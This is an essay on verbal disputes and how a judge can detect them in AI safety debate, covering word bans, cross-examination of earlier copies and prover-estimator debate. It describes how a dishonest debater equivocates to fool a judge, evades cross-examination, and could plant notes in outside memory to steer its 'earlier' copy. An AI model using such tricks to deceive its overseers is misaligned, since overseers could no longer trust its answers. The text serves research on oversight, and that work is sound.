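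Banning the words "free will" may give different results depending on who is arguing. A compatibilist holds that people could have free will even if earlier events determined everything they did, and an incompatibilist denies it. Without the words, the two may still disagree about whether people in such a world would be morally responsible for their actions. That suggests a substantive dispute, although a careful judge would repeat the test on "morally responsible". Or they may agree that people in such a world could have a limited degree of responsibility, but not the stronger degree that would justify punishing them because they deserve it. Then they seem to differ only over how much responsibility "free will" requires. Chalmers suggests that the philosophers P.F. Strawson and Galen Strawson may disagree about responsibility itself, whereas J.J.C. Smart and Derk Pereboom may differ only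 over the phrase.

When each party offers a definition, Chalmers uses a variant that he calls the subscript gambit. Suppose one party says that freedom is the ability to do what one wants, and the other says that it is the ability to ultimately originate one's choices. We ban "freedom", call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂, and ask whether the parties disagree about either. They might disagree about whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. Or they might agree that freedom₁ is somewhat valuable and brings a weaker kind of responsibility, and that freedom₂ would be more valuable. In that case, they probably disagreed only about the word.

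Other writers recommend similar practices. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess, in *Interpretation and Preciseness* (1953), advised replacing an unclear sentence with a more precise one that rules out some of the original's readings and adds none. Two people who do this to the same sentence may discover that they were defending different claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI risk, based his version on a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. In his essay *Taboo Your Words* (2008), two people argue over whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. Their disagreement disappears when they stop using the word "sound", because one is talking about vibrations in the air and the other about somebody's experience of hearing.

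### A debate round without the word

A debate could include a round of this kind whenever the judge suspects a word:

1. The judge bans the word and its obvious synonyms.
2. Each debater, without seeing the other's answer, lists short claims that it thinks its opponent rejects.
3. Each debater marks every claim on the opponent's list as accepted, rejected or uncertain.
4. If either debater rejects a claim, the judge applies the counterfactual test to it. If the claim passes, the debate continues on that claim, and the judge bans any further word in it that looks suspicious.
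5. If the debaters accept everything on both lists, the judge treats the dispute as verbal.

In the fourth step, the judge should ask what a reasonable person who used the word in the same way would do, not whether this debater would concede. A debater with an assigned side might never concede anything.

Suppose the question is whether version 2 of a software library, a collection of ready-made functions that other programs use, is "backward compatible" with version 1. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, the file that a computer runs. Version 2 adds an optional setting to one function. Old source code, which leaves the setting out, still compiles and gives the same results. But old binaries fail to start because they need the earlier form of the function, which version 2 no longer includes.

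Alice argues that version 2 is backward compatible, and Bob argues that it isn't. The judge bans "backward compatible", "compatible" and "breaking change". Alice then writes that old source code compiles without edits, and Bob writes that old binaries fail to start. Each accepts the other's claim and has nothing to add that the other would reject, so the dispute is verbal. Splitting the disputed word into subscripted terms leads to the same conclusion. Call an update compatible₁ if old source code still compiles and gives the same results, and compatible₂ if old binaries also keep working. Alice and Bob agree that version 2 is compatible₁ but not compatible₂.

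Suppose instead that old source code compiles and old binaries start, but the debaters disagree about the result of a function that counts the days between two dates. Alice says that for 1 March and 8 March, version 2 returns 7, just as version 1 did. Bob says that version 2 also counts the first day and returns 8. Both can say this without the banned word. If they agreed on which number version 2 returns, they would have no reason left to disagree about whether the update is backward compatible. Their dispute is therefore substantive, and the judge can settle it by running the function.

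A real dispute might combine the two situations. Suppose the debaters agree that old binaries fail, but disagree about whether the function returns 7 or 8. Even if Bob accepted that it returns 7, he would still deny that the update is backward compatible, because old binaries fail. The disagreement about the function therefore fails the counterfactual test, and a judge who applied the test literally would wrongly dismiss it as verbal. The subscript variant avoids this mistake. Alice says version 2 is compatible₁, and Bob says it isn't, because he thinks old source code now gives different results. They agree that it isn't compatible₂. This leaves one factual disagreement, which the judge can again settle by running the function.

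The counterfactual test can also let through a disagreement that has nothing to do with the dispute. Suppose Alice and Bob agree that old source code works and old binaries don't, but disagree about whether the developers ran all their tests before the release. Alice thinks they did, and if she learned otherwise she would doubt even that the source code works. Bob thinks they didn't, and if he learned otherwise he would conclude that the binaries must work after all. If they agreed either that the tests were run or that they weren't, they would also agree about whether the release is "backward compatible". Their disagreement about the tests passes the counterfactual test, even though the original dispute is wholly verbal. Chalmers describes this possibility in the abstract and expects such cases to be uncommon, because the parties must also disagree about what the tests are evidence for.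 He thinks they do little harm, since the parties end up discussing something real. They could do more harm in a debate between AI systems, where a judge who learned which debater was right about the tests might reward that debater for its answer to the original question.

### "But is it really backward compatible?"

Bob might accept every claim on Alice's list and still insist that there is a question left, whether *real* backward compatibility is compatible₁ or compatible₂. Chalmers has met philosophers who react this way, and he finds it hard to see what they are still asking. Perhaps Alice and Bob want to know how people in some community use the phrase, which linguists could investigate, or which definition fits the concept they themselves think with, which is a matter for psychology. They would learn nothing more about the software from either answer.

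Somebody could make the question matter by offering a prize that pays only if the man goes round the squirrel. Chalmers replies that we could then award the prize by settling how people use "go round". He contrasts this with a dispute about the exact position of a particle, which is normally pointless too. If the path of an asteroid heading for Earth depended on that position, we couldn't find the answer by studying language.

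Like the prize, the reward in an AI debate gives Alice and Bob a reason to keep arguing over "backward compatible" after they have agreed about the software.

Sassarini (2025), in *Frege Puzzles in Metaphysical Debates*, gives more weight to disputes about what something is, and treats them as cases of a puzzle that the logician Gottlob Frege raised in 1892. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" both name the planet Venus, but someone can accept that Hesperus is visible in the evening without accepting that Phosphorus is. Discovering that Hesperus is Phosphorus took a lot of astronomy. By analogy, people might disagree about whether backward compatibility is compatible₁ without disagreeing about the meaning of a word. However, the astronomers still had observations to make, while Alice and Bob already agree about everything they could observe. Even if the analogy holds, it gives a judge little reason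 to let them continue.

### When there are no words left

Chalmers describes the method as a heuristic, not a definition or a mechanical procedure. One reason is that the parties must find a disagreement that is *not verbal*, so whoever applies the method must already be able to recognise some verbal disputes. This makes the method circular as a definition, but a judge can still use clear cases to decide unclear ones. For example, a judge may not know whether a dispute over "backward compatible" is verbal, but be confident that a dispute over whether a function returns 7 or 8 is not.

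The exception for basic words is more serious. In a language whose only predicate is "tall", people could have a factual dispute about whether someone is tall, but if we ban the word, nobody can say anything relevant to it. Chalmers calls this vocabulary exhaustion, and he thinks it happens in English too. Suppose a Kantian thinks that an act is right if it respects certain duties, and a consequentialist thinks that it is right if it has the best consequences. If we ban "right", they will disagree about what people "ought" to do. If we ban "ought" as well, they will soon have no words left to state their disagreement. They may still disagree about whether the act is right, even if they agree on every non-moral fact about it. Few people would conclude that the two agree about morality, yet the ban gives the same result here as it does for a verbal dispute.

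For Chalmers, such a dispute has reached bedrock, meaning that it is substantive but involves a concept so basic that nobody can explain the disagreement in more basic terms. His other examples are whether mice are conscious and whether anything exists apart from particles. He also lists some concepts of logic, space and time as candidates. Most words clearly don't belong on the list. If two people disagree about whether a vehicle is a car, but agree about everything they can say of it without using "car" or a synonym, they disagree about the word. The same is surely true of "backward compatible".

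In *Verbal Disputes and Philosophical Progress*, a later version of the same work, Chalmers compares this with an idea of Rudolf Carnap's. If people could define all their terms using a fixed stock of primitive ones, they could compare definitions to see whether their dispute was merely verbal, and continue any substantive dispute in the primitive terms. Chalmers doubts that most words have such definitions, but he keeps the idea of a basic vocabulary for conducting the disputes that remain.

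Nobody has a reliable way to decide which words are bedrock. Chalmers counts it as evidence that a concept is bedrock if it keeps turning up in analyses of other concepts and resists analysis itself, or if nobody can find a more basic disagreement behind disputes about it. But people might just not have found one yet. Daniel Dennett, for example, argued that once we know what a creature can do, such as tell things apart and report on its own states, no real question remains about whether it is conscious. Chalmers disagrees. Two debaters could agree on everything a mouse can do and still dispute whether it is conscious. A judge who sided with Dennett would call their dispute verbal, and one who sided with Chalmers would not. Other philosophers deny that any concepts are more basic than the rest. On their view, a judge can use the method to move from "conscious" to "see" or from "see" to "conscious",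 and has no principled reason to stop at either word.

Developers could avoid some of this trouble by choosing which questions to debate. Buhl and colleagues already leave value judgements out of their safety case, which would exclude many moral questions. A judge may also lack the vocabulary to follow the restated dispute, which is likely to be a more common problem than bedrock. For example, Alice and Bob might restate their dispute precisely in terms of how compilers name functions, but that wouldn't help a judge who doesn't know how compilers work.

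### Belief and meaning

After a successful ban, the judge still has to interpret the debaters' other words. The philosopher W.V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary, who can only observe which sentences its speakers accept in which circumstances. Donald Davidson pointed out that whether people accept a sentence depends on both what it means to them and what they believe, so the linguist has to work out both from the same behaviour. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he gives the example of a companion who sees a ketch sail past and admires the handsome "yawl". Both boats have two masts, but the smaller mast stands in a different place on each. The companion may have misjudged the mast's position, or may use "yawl" for what other people call a ketch.

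If we ban "yawl" and ask the companion where the mast is, the companion will answer in other words, and we will still have to decide what those words mean and whether the companion believes something false about masts. In *Disagreement and Misunderstanding Across Cultures*, the philosopher Hans Rott repeats Quine's remark that radical translation begins at home, and argues that this problem arises even between people who seem to speak the same language.

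Davidson didn't conclude that we can never tell a false belief from an unusual meaning. He thought we can make sense of a disagreement only by assuming that the speaker agrees with us about most other things, and Rott likewise holds that any disagreement must rest on some more basic agreement. Alice, Bob and the judge already agree about plenty of other things. To explain away Bob's claim that the function returns 8, the judge would have to suppose that he means something peculiar by "returns" or "8", although he uses both normally everywhere else. It is much more likely that Bob and Alice disagree about what the function returns.

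This principle of charity helps less with bedrock words. Suppose one community says only humans are conscious, and another, just as thoughtful and well informed, says flies are too. A charitable interpreter would conclude that they use "conscious" differently. Chalmers thinks they could share the concept and really disagree, because such a concept doesn't get its meaning from its connections with other concepts, so people can be badly wrong about where it applies.

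Quine's linguist observes people who have no reason to mislead anyone, but Bob may have one. He may reject a sentence because of what he takes it to mean, because of what he believes, or because the developer told him to argue for "no". Rott quotes a criterion that Wittgenstein wrote around 1933: "What can be removed by an explanation I call a misunderstanding." This criterion is less suited to debaters who want to win than to people who want to understand each other.

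Rott also shows in *A Puzzle About Disputes and Disagreements* (2015) that four principles for sorting disputes, each plausible on its own, are incompatible. He divides the claims that people can make in their own language into "basic" and "interesting" ones, which he admits is an idealisation. When two people dispute an interesting claim, the principles are meant to determine whether they really disagree or just have different concepts.

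His example is whether Sarai lied in chapter 12 of Genesis. Her husband Abram, afraid that the Egyptians will kill him to get her, asks her to say that she is his sister. According to a later chapter, she is his half-sister. Plausible tests could conflict here. Suppose two readers agree about who said what, who was related to whom and what everybody intended, but one says that Sarai lied and the other that she merely misled people. Their agreement about the facts suggests that they differ only over what "lie" means. But if they also define lying in the same words, that suggests they share the concept and really disagree. A judge who treated both signs as conclusive would have to call the dispute both verbal and substantive. The method of elimination relies on agreement about the facts, so a judge who uses it should decide beforehand that this agreement counts for more than matching definitions.

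### Words that the debaters must share

If a judge can explain any disagreement as a difference in meaning, a losing debater can ask for that explanation every time. Restall (2015), in *Merely Verbal Disputes and Coordinating on Logical Constants*, shows what this would cost. He describes a language by which combinations of assertions and denials are coherent, and writes $X \vdash Y$ when nobody can coherently assert everything in $X$ and deny everything in $Y$. Suppose Alice asserts a sentence $C$ and Bob denies it. Translations $t_A$ and $t_B$ of their languages into a shared language resolve the dispute if

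$$t_A(C) \nvdash t_B(C),$$

that is, if one person could coherently assert what Alice's sentence becomes and deny what Bob's becomes. William James did this for the squirrel by separating two senses of "going round".

We can resolve every dispute in this way by combining Alice's whole language and Bob's whole language into a larger one, and treating each word of hers as different from the same word of his. As long as Alice and Bob were each coherent to begin with, they no longer disagree about anything. Restall calls this "the way of the undergraduate relativist". But then nothing Alice says has any bearing on what Bob says. If a person could coherently assert or deny each of two claims, one hers and one his, then no sentence that anyone could coherently assert in the combined language implies both, so we cannot join them with "and". For example, a judge could not conclude that old source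 code compiles *and* old binaries fail if one half came from Alice and the other from Bob.

A useful translation therefore has to preserve something, and Restall asks what follows if it preserves logical words. A word works as "and" if asserting "$A$ and $B$" always has the same consequences as asserting $A$ and asserting $B$. Suppose Alice's word $\wedge$ and Bob's word $\&$ both follow this rule in the shared language. Then

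$$A \,\&\, B \vdash A \,\&\, B \;\Rightarrow\; A, B \vdash A \,\&\, B \;\Rightarrow\; A \wedge B \vdash A \,\&\, B,$$

where Bob's rule justifies the first step and Alice's the second. The same argument works in reverse, so the two words are equivalent. If Alice asserts "$A$ and $B$" and Bob denies it, they must differ over $A$ or over $B$, and neither can blame "and".

A similar proof covers "not". Intuitionist logicians deny that "not not $p$" always implies $p$, and classical logicians accept it. Restall proves that if each side's "not" follows at least the intuitionist's rules in the shared language, the two are equivalent, which leaves the logicians to disagree about which inferences are valid. This bears on Quine's charge that logicians who reject "$p$ or not $p$" are merely changing the subject. The same result holds for "there is" if both parties accept the same terms as meaningful,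 and for "possibly" under a comparable condition. Two people can still mean the same by "there is" and disagree about whether there is only one thing or many.

Restall says only that merely verbal disputes over logical words might be impossible "in a certain sense". People can still use "and" differently if one of them means "and then", which doesn't follow the rules for "and". But a judge could ask both debaters at the start to accept the rules for "and" and "not", and then hold them to those rules. This helps with some of the words for which the method of elimination is least useful, since Chalmers counts "not" and "exists" among the possible bedrock terms, but no comparable rules fix the meanings of "ought" or "conscious".

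### How a debater could abuse the ban

The debaters choose their own substitutes for the banned word, and will presumably choose ones that help them win. In the version of the example where only old binaries fail, Bob could write that the update "abandons existing users", and Alice could write that it "needs only a routine rebuild". Both are describing the fact that users must recompile their programs, but the judge now sees a disagreement over "abandons" and may think it is substantive. The judge can ban "abandons" too, but a debater can probably invent loaded words faster than a judge can ban them. A stricter rule would require each claim to come with a way to check it, such as a program to run or a document to quote. This would suit the software example, but it would exclude claims that nobody can easily check, which are the main reason developers want debate.

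Bob could also reject every restatement because none of them captures what backward compatibility is. That is no objection, because a restatement only has to express part of the original dispute, and few words have exact definitions anyway. The judge can ask Bob for a claim of his own that Alice rejects. If he has none, he can only say that the word is bedrock, which is hard to believe of "backward compatible". It would be more plausible for a word like "harmful", which is closer to "ought".

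Debaters can also exploit the lists of accepted claims. If Bob expects to do badly once the judge calls the dispute verbal, he can make it look substantive by denying a fact he would otherwise have accepted. To discourage this, the judge could penalise a debater for rejecting a claim that turns out to be true, at least where somebody can check. Alice might instead try to make a substantive dispute look verbal. When the function returns 8, she could say that by "returns" she meant the value before the function adds the extra day. An earlier copy of Alice might be able to tell the judge whether she meant that all along. If she makes the same excuse for one word after another, she is in the position of Restall's undergraduate, and her own arguments no longer count against Bob's.

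The debaters might also argue about whether their dispute is "verbal", especially if their reward depends on the answer. Chalmers would give up this word too if somebody insisted that the dispute between campers who defer to their community isn't verbal in any sense. He suggests calling it "schmerbal" instead, since nothing substantive depends on the label. A judge could likewise ban "verbal" and ask whether either debater expects the software to do anything that the other doesn't expect.

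## Can cross-examination catch a debater who changes what a word means?

Banning one word doesn't stop a debater from changing the meaning of the others. In the software example, Alice could claim halfway through that she had always meant something else by "returns", and the judge would have no other evidence of what she meant. Cross-examination lets her opponent check the claim by questioning a copy of Alice from earlier in the debate, before she knew which meaning would help her. The opponent can then quote the copy's answer to the judge.

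Cross-examination is a promising way to expose a debater who switches between two meanings of a word. It helps much less when each debater consistently uses a different meaning, as in the dispute about the squirrel, because neither gives inconsistent answers.

### The 2019 experiments

Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving led the work behind this rule at OpenAI in the second half of 2019 (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, *Writeup*). People played the AI systems. An honest debater defended the right answer to a question, and a dishonest one defended a clearly worse answer. The team took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need more understanding than calculation. One was whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

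The target was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. The team set the bar this high because it wanted honesty to have a clear and systematic advantage, which a small statistical edge over a baseline would not have shown.

In the first debates, debaters took turns writing whatever they liked, and even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably tell who was right. The dishonest debater could ignore awkward questions or pretend not to understand them. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater stalled by asking what "the density varying" meant, then changed the subject with a new question.

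Barnes and colleagues therefore gave the debates a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four smaller claims, totalling at most 250 characters, and then object to parts of each other's argument. A debater can concede or challenge an objection. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the judge decides the debate mainly by the last round, which should have a narrow topic. The team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue, to make the test hard.

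The team also wanted questions with one clearly right answer for anybody who understood the problem. While preparing dishonest arguments, the researchers noticed that the wording of several promising questions left room for a reasonable case for a different answer. They hoped to fix these questions by changing the set-up. That made sense for studying dishonesty, but it removed disputes like the one about the squirrel, so we can learn little from these experiments about how judges would handle such disputes.

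### How a debater exploits an ambiguous word

The new structure made ambiguity a bigger problem. A small claim is harder to interpret apart from the argument around it, and 250 characters leave little room for definitions. The judge couldn't simply rule against any debater who was ambiguous, because honest debaters were ambiguous too.

Barnes and colleagues describe the trick with a simple schema. The dishonest debater wants to establish $Y$ and argues:

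1. $X$ is true.
2. $X$ implies $Y$.
3. Therefore $Y$.

But $X$ has two reasonable readings. $X_1$ is true but doesn't imply $Y$, and $X_2$ implies $Y$ but is false. If the opponent challenges step 1, the debater claims to have meant $X_1$, and if the opponent challenges step 2, the debater claims to have meant $X_2$. Either reply is fine by itself, but no single reading supports both steps. This equivocation resembles the "motte and bailey" fallacy, in which somebody makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

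The trick came up in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble inside, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The water doesn't spill, because a floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, and losing the air hardly changes the iceberg's weight. But more of the *ice* is now under water, because the bubble no longer takes up some of the space below the waterline. "The iceberg's displacement increases" is therefore true of the ice alone but false of the ice and air together, and the water would spill only if it were true in the second sense.

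"Displacement" might also include the air that the iceberg pushes aside above the water. "Weight" might mean mass times gravity or the net downward force, which differ slightly because air buoys the iceberg up. The honest debater could point out that the opponent had used one quantity to argue that the water would spill and was now defending another. Barnes and colleagues thought this might work sometimes, but it didn't seem to work reliably. They expected the problem to get much worse with less familiar concepts.

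A debate about prime numbers gives a simple example of the same trick. The dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. The debater can support this by saying that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, both counts are right, but their sum counts 5 twice. If "between" excludes 5, the ranges don't overlap, but the second contains only one prime, 7.

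### Questioning an earlier copy

Under the cross-examination rule, a debater asks a question of at most 200 characters about something the opponent wrote earlier. The experimenters then create a copy of the opponent as it was just after writing that text, and the copy answers in at most 200 characters. This happens out of the judge's sight, so it takes none of the judge's time. If the answer is useful, the questioner can put both the question and the answer into the transcript in place of an argument.

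In the debate about primes, the honest debater asks the copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. The copy replies that it means greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest debater can then challenge the count of two, because 7 is the only prime in that range. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have accepted the count and challenged the addition.

The rule works by changing who chooses first. Without it, the honest debater picks a step to challenge, and the dishonest debater then picks the meaning that protects that step. Under the rule, the copy has seen nothing that happened after it made the claim, so it has to pick a meaning without knowing which step will be challenged. The honest debater chooses the challenge after hearing the copy's answer.

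For the iceberg, the honest debater could ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the volume of ice below the waterline or to the volume of ice and air. Each possible answer gives the honest debater something to use:

| What the copies answer | What the honest debater can do |
|---|---|
| Only the ice | Accept that the displacement increases, and object that this doesn't make the water spill |
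| The ice and the air | Object that this displacement doesn't increase, because the air escapes instead of sinking |
| Sometimes one and sometimes the other | Show the judge two answers that conflict |
| Neither, or no answer | Rephrase the question to meet the complaint, and quote any further refusal as evasion |

The questioner can ask the same question roughly ten times and choose which answer to show. This helps against a debater who usually gives one answer but occasionally gives the other by mistake. It could also hurt an honest debater who words the same answer slightly differently each time, since an opponent could quote the two versions that look least alike. A judge could guard against this by asking to see all ten.

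### What cross-examination adds in theory

In the original debate game, optimal play can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but no limit on time. Barnes and colleagues report a proof that cross-examination extends this to NEXP. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, along with problems whose "yes" answers have proofs a computer can check, even if those proofs are exponentially longer than the question.

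Cross-examination helps by removing ambiguity. Suppose Alice, the dishonest debater, gives a wrong final result for a very long computation whose memory at any moment is too large for the judge to read. The debaters could try the halving method from the first example about primes, in which Alice says what the memory contained halfway through and Bob challenges one of the halves. But Alice can only describe the memory vaguely, and after a couple of halvings, her descriptions of the beginning, middle and end of the disputed stretch are all vague. A huge number of exact middle states would make the first half correct, and a huge number of others would make the second half correct, but no state would do both. As in the smaller iceberg argument, Bob can't say which half is wrong because Alice hasn't committed herself to an exact state.

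Cross-examination lets Bob question copies of Alice from the start of the debate, which know nothing about later rounds. He can ask them for the value of any single bit of memory at any point in the computation. If they answer consistently, Alice has in effect committed in advance to a complete record of the computation, although nobody writes it out. A record that ends in a wrong result must contain a wrong step. Bob can narrow the debate down to that step, and the judge needs to read only the few bits involved. If Alice gives different values for those bits, Bob can quote her earlier copies.

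The argument needs some strong assumptions. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the argument treats both debaters as having unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues also assume that the debaters are copies of each other, so each knows everything the other knows. Bob can then predict what Alice's copies will say, or at least how often they will say it, and use those predictions to plan his challenges.

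In the computation, Bob asks for a 0 or a 1, and neither of them can misunderstand the answer, but in the iceberg debate the clarifying answer is more words, which may need clarifying themselves. Barnes and colleagues worked out the case where one question is enough, but offered only what they called a "hand-wavy argument" that the rule would handle worse cases.

### Evasion, and teams of people

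Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and looked promising in several examples. Their evidence was informal. It came from their own practice debates, mostly within the team, and included no measured comparison with debates without cross-examination.

They thought a debater might still beat cross-examination by being evasive. Asked whether a claim is true, a debater could reply that the claim puts the matter in the wrong way and isn't really true or false. They answered that the debater then can't use the claim later, because the opponent would quote the reply. This seems right for the iceberg. But James also said that the question about the squirrel had no simple yes or no answer, and some of the campers called that evasive too. A judge who punished every such reply would discourage debaters from pointing out a real ambiguity. The judge could reasonably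 require debaters to do what James did next, which was to name the two senses and say what followed from each. An evasive debater avoids doing this.

Training might also go wrong. A debater does best if its copies agree with one another but its opponent can't predict their answers. Barnes and colleagues compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of one another, teammates lose unless they make the same move, and they can't coordinate secretly. They suspected that this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that neither side would want to change, and that models trained on it might behave strangely.

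People can't be copied, so the team devised two substitutes. The first relies on good faith. If an answer surprises the questioner, the debaters go back to the round where the disputed words first appeared and replay the debate from there. The second uses teams of two. Alice and Bob debate while their partners wait outside, and both can write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If Alice suspects that Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner reads the debate and the notes up to the original claim, then answers the same question that Bob answered. Alice's partner reads both answers and guesses which one Bob's partner wrote. If Bob has changed his meaning to suit the debate, the two answers should be easy to tell apart. A correct guess wins the debate for Alice's team.

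The team had not tested this version, and readers soon found problems with it. One pointed out that a blind guess is right half the time, so a team that expected to lose should make the challenge even if it suspected nothing. Another suggested letting Alice ask a yes-or-no question and win if Bob and his partner answered differently. This reader admitted that Alice could then ask something so obscure that two honest people might disagree, such as a more sophisticated version of the question of whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a sound. Two people may answer that question differently without either having changed what they mean by "sound", so Bob could lose because Alice's question was ambiguous.

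### What later researchers did with the idea

A developer can easily imitate an earlier copy of a language model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving the question to the same model with the earlier debate messages removed from its context, the text it reads before answering. They also drop the assumption that the honest side has unlimited computing power. In one of their protocols, Alice writes out her whole chain of reasoning, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step, so the amount of human judgement needed doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses the same technique to prove that any problem an efficient debate can settle needs only a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

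In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use one model instead of two debaters. Their checker saves the model's state and restores it before each question, so no answer can depend on the other questions. They prove that this is as powerful as questioning several models that can't communicate. The method doesn't require the model to be honest, but their efficient protocol works only for computations whose result would stay the same even if a small proportion of the answers from the human or database they consult were wrong. In a small demonstration with images of handwritten digits, the checker consulted an image classifier about 80 times to verify a computation that had consulted it 67 million times.

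They also warn that the guarantee fails if the model has outside memory that the checker doesn't restore. In cross-examination, an AI agent that keeps notes in a file could leave itself a message about which meaning to give, and the "earlier" copy would read it.

Cross-examination is little help when neither debater can find the error. In 2019, Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. The dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle, which relates the speed of a fluid to its pressure. Barnes was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but couldn't find the faulty step. Researchers now call this the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Alice claims that a huge number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides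 the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains one. Both debaters can quickly test whether the number is prime and see that she is wrong, but Bob would have to find a factor to show which range contains one, and that could take longer than he has. Alice means the same thing throughout, so her copies would all give the same answers under cross-examination.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob doesn't have to find the error. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks one and earns a reward if she correctly says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a probability of 90%, and Alice can't expect to gain much whichever she picks. An honest Bob can provably do this with computing power comparable to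 Alice's.

The drawback is that Alice can lose with a correct argument if small changes in the probabilities of her smaller claims would have a large effect on her conclusion. An argument without this weakness is called stable. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a majority would still find so after a few of them turned out to be flawed, but a mathematical proof can fail because of one bad step. A corrected version of the main theorem appeared in July 2026, after some of the paper's authors found an error in the original definition of stability.

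This protocol still needs something like cross-examination, because the proof assumes that every smaller claim has one right answer. Suppose Alice says that the iceberg's displacement increases, and Bob, unsure which displacement she means, says 50%. Alice could pick this claim, say that 50% is too low, and explain that she meant the ice alone. She would be choosing the meaning after seeing Bob's number, which an earlier copy of her can't do. The protocol does use the idea of cross-examination in its last round, where it asks Alice for her evidence "with no other debate context".

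Even accurate and consistent debaters have some freedom in what they say. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse a debate with cross-examination in which one debater has to report many probabilities. They show that the debater can slant each report too slightly to lose, and that over many rounds the judge can learn a good deal from the slants about something outside the question. They add that debaters who make only correct claims can still choose which ones to make, in what order, and how to frame them. Presumably they can also choose which sense of a word to use, as long as they keep to it.

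### One debater who shifts, and two who differ

Suppose each side in the squirrel debate questions copies of the other about what "goes round" means. The first debater's copies always give the compass sense, and the second's always give the sense that depends on the squirrel's front, sides and back. Each debater's claims are all true in that debater's own sense, so neither side finds a contradiction to quote. In the iceberg example, by contrast, whichever meaning the copy chose made one of the debater's own claims fail.

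Each debater learns what the other means, but has little reason to tell the judge that both answers are right in their own sense. The judge would not expect this either. In 2019, the team told judges that exactly one debater was trying to be helpful and make true claims, so a judge who heard two consistent debaters would try to work out which one was dishonest. The team also told judges to accept any claim that both debaters agreed on, which saves time but lets through claims that the debaters accept in the same words but with different meanings.

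It would help to change the rule slightly so that the judge, instead of the opponent, puts the same clarifying question to copies of both debaters and compares their answers. The copies should be taken just after the debaters write their opening arguments. The 2019 rules have them write these at the same time, so neither copy would have seen the other debater's case.

| First debater's copies | Second debater's copies | Likely explanation |
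|---|---|---|
| Always give one sense | Always give the same sense | They disagree about something other than this word |
| Always give one sense | Always give a different sense | The dispute is at least partly about the word |
| Keep changing | Always give one sense | The first debater is equivocating, or finds the question unclear |
| Keep changing | Keep changing | The word or the question is too vague |

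The second row doesn't prove that the dispute is *wholly* verbal. To find out, the judge would still have to ban the phrase and see whether the debaters disagreed about anything else, such as whether the man finished his circuit. But the judge can use the matched question to identify which phrase to ban instead of guessing.

The judge can also ask about sentences that the debaters *agree* on. If the two sets of copies give different senses, the agreement is merely verbal. Ordinary cross-examination would probably miss this, because debaters have no reason to question a claim they accept. The judge can't check every word, but could check the few that the verdict depends on.

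A debater might answer that it uses the phrase in its ordinary English meaning, like the campers who insisted on plain English "round". Both debaters could give this same answer, so the judge should ask about a new case. For example, the judge could ask whether a man who walks once round a house has gone round a cat inside that keeps turning to face him. The debater who relies on compass points should say yes, and the other should say no. A multiple-choice question would make the answers easier to compare. These questions don't settle who should win, or whether the judge should instead ask which answer is better, but they would at least stop the judge from trying to work out which debater is lying.

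### Can copies of one model have a verbal dispute?

Experimenters often use one model for both debaters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o argued that a factual claim was true and another argued that it was false. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) instructs each debater to argue for its assigned statement until the end and never concede. Two copies of a model presumably start with the same beliefs and vocabulary, so they might seem unable to misunderstand each other.

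A shared vocabulary rules out some verbal disputes. One copy of a model is unlikely to misunderstand a word that the other understands, as Anna misunderstood "billion". But William James's campers all spoke English, and they still disagreed because "go round" has two senses that any English speaker can use. Two copies can also use different senses of a word, because each gets a different instruction with the question. A copy told to argue for "yes" will look for a sense in which "yes" is right.

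The result would not be a verbal dispute as Vermeulen, Knoll and Miller define it, because copies that share all their knowledge would not misunderstand each other. But a judge who treated their debate as a disagreement about the facts would make the same mistake as with any other pair.

Using one model has a practical advantage, because the judge can question copies that have no assigned side. Suppose nineteen out of twenty copies say that the man has gone round the cat. The debater who relies on the squirrel's front and back has then adopted a sense that the model rarely uses on its own. The judge shouldn't hold this against the debater, since the person asking the question may have meant that sense, but the judge now knows where the difference came from. If the copies split ten to ten, the phrase is ambiguous even to the model, and the developer would do better to reword the question before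 the debate.

However, two copies of the same model will tend to misread a word in the same way. If both take "significant" in its statistical sense and the judge takes it to mean "large", their answers to a matched question will agree. A developer could pair two different models instead, which might reveal some of these misreadings. But each debater would then be less able to predict what the other's copies will say, and the argument for NEXP depends on that ability.

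## How well do AI models detect that two parties use a word differently?

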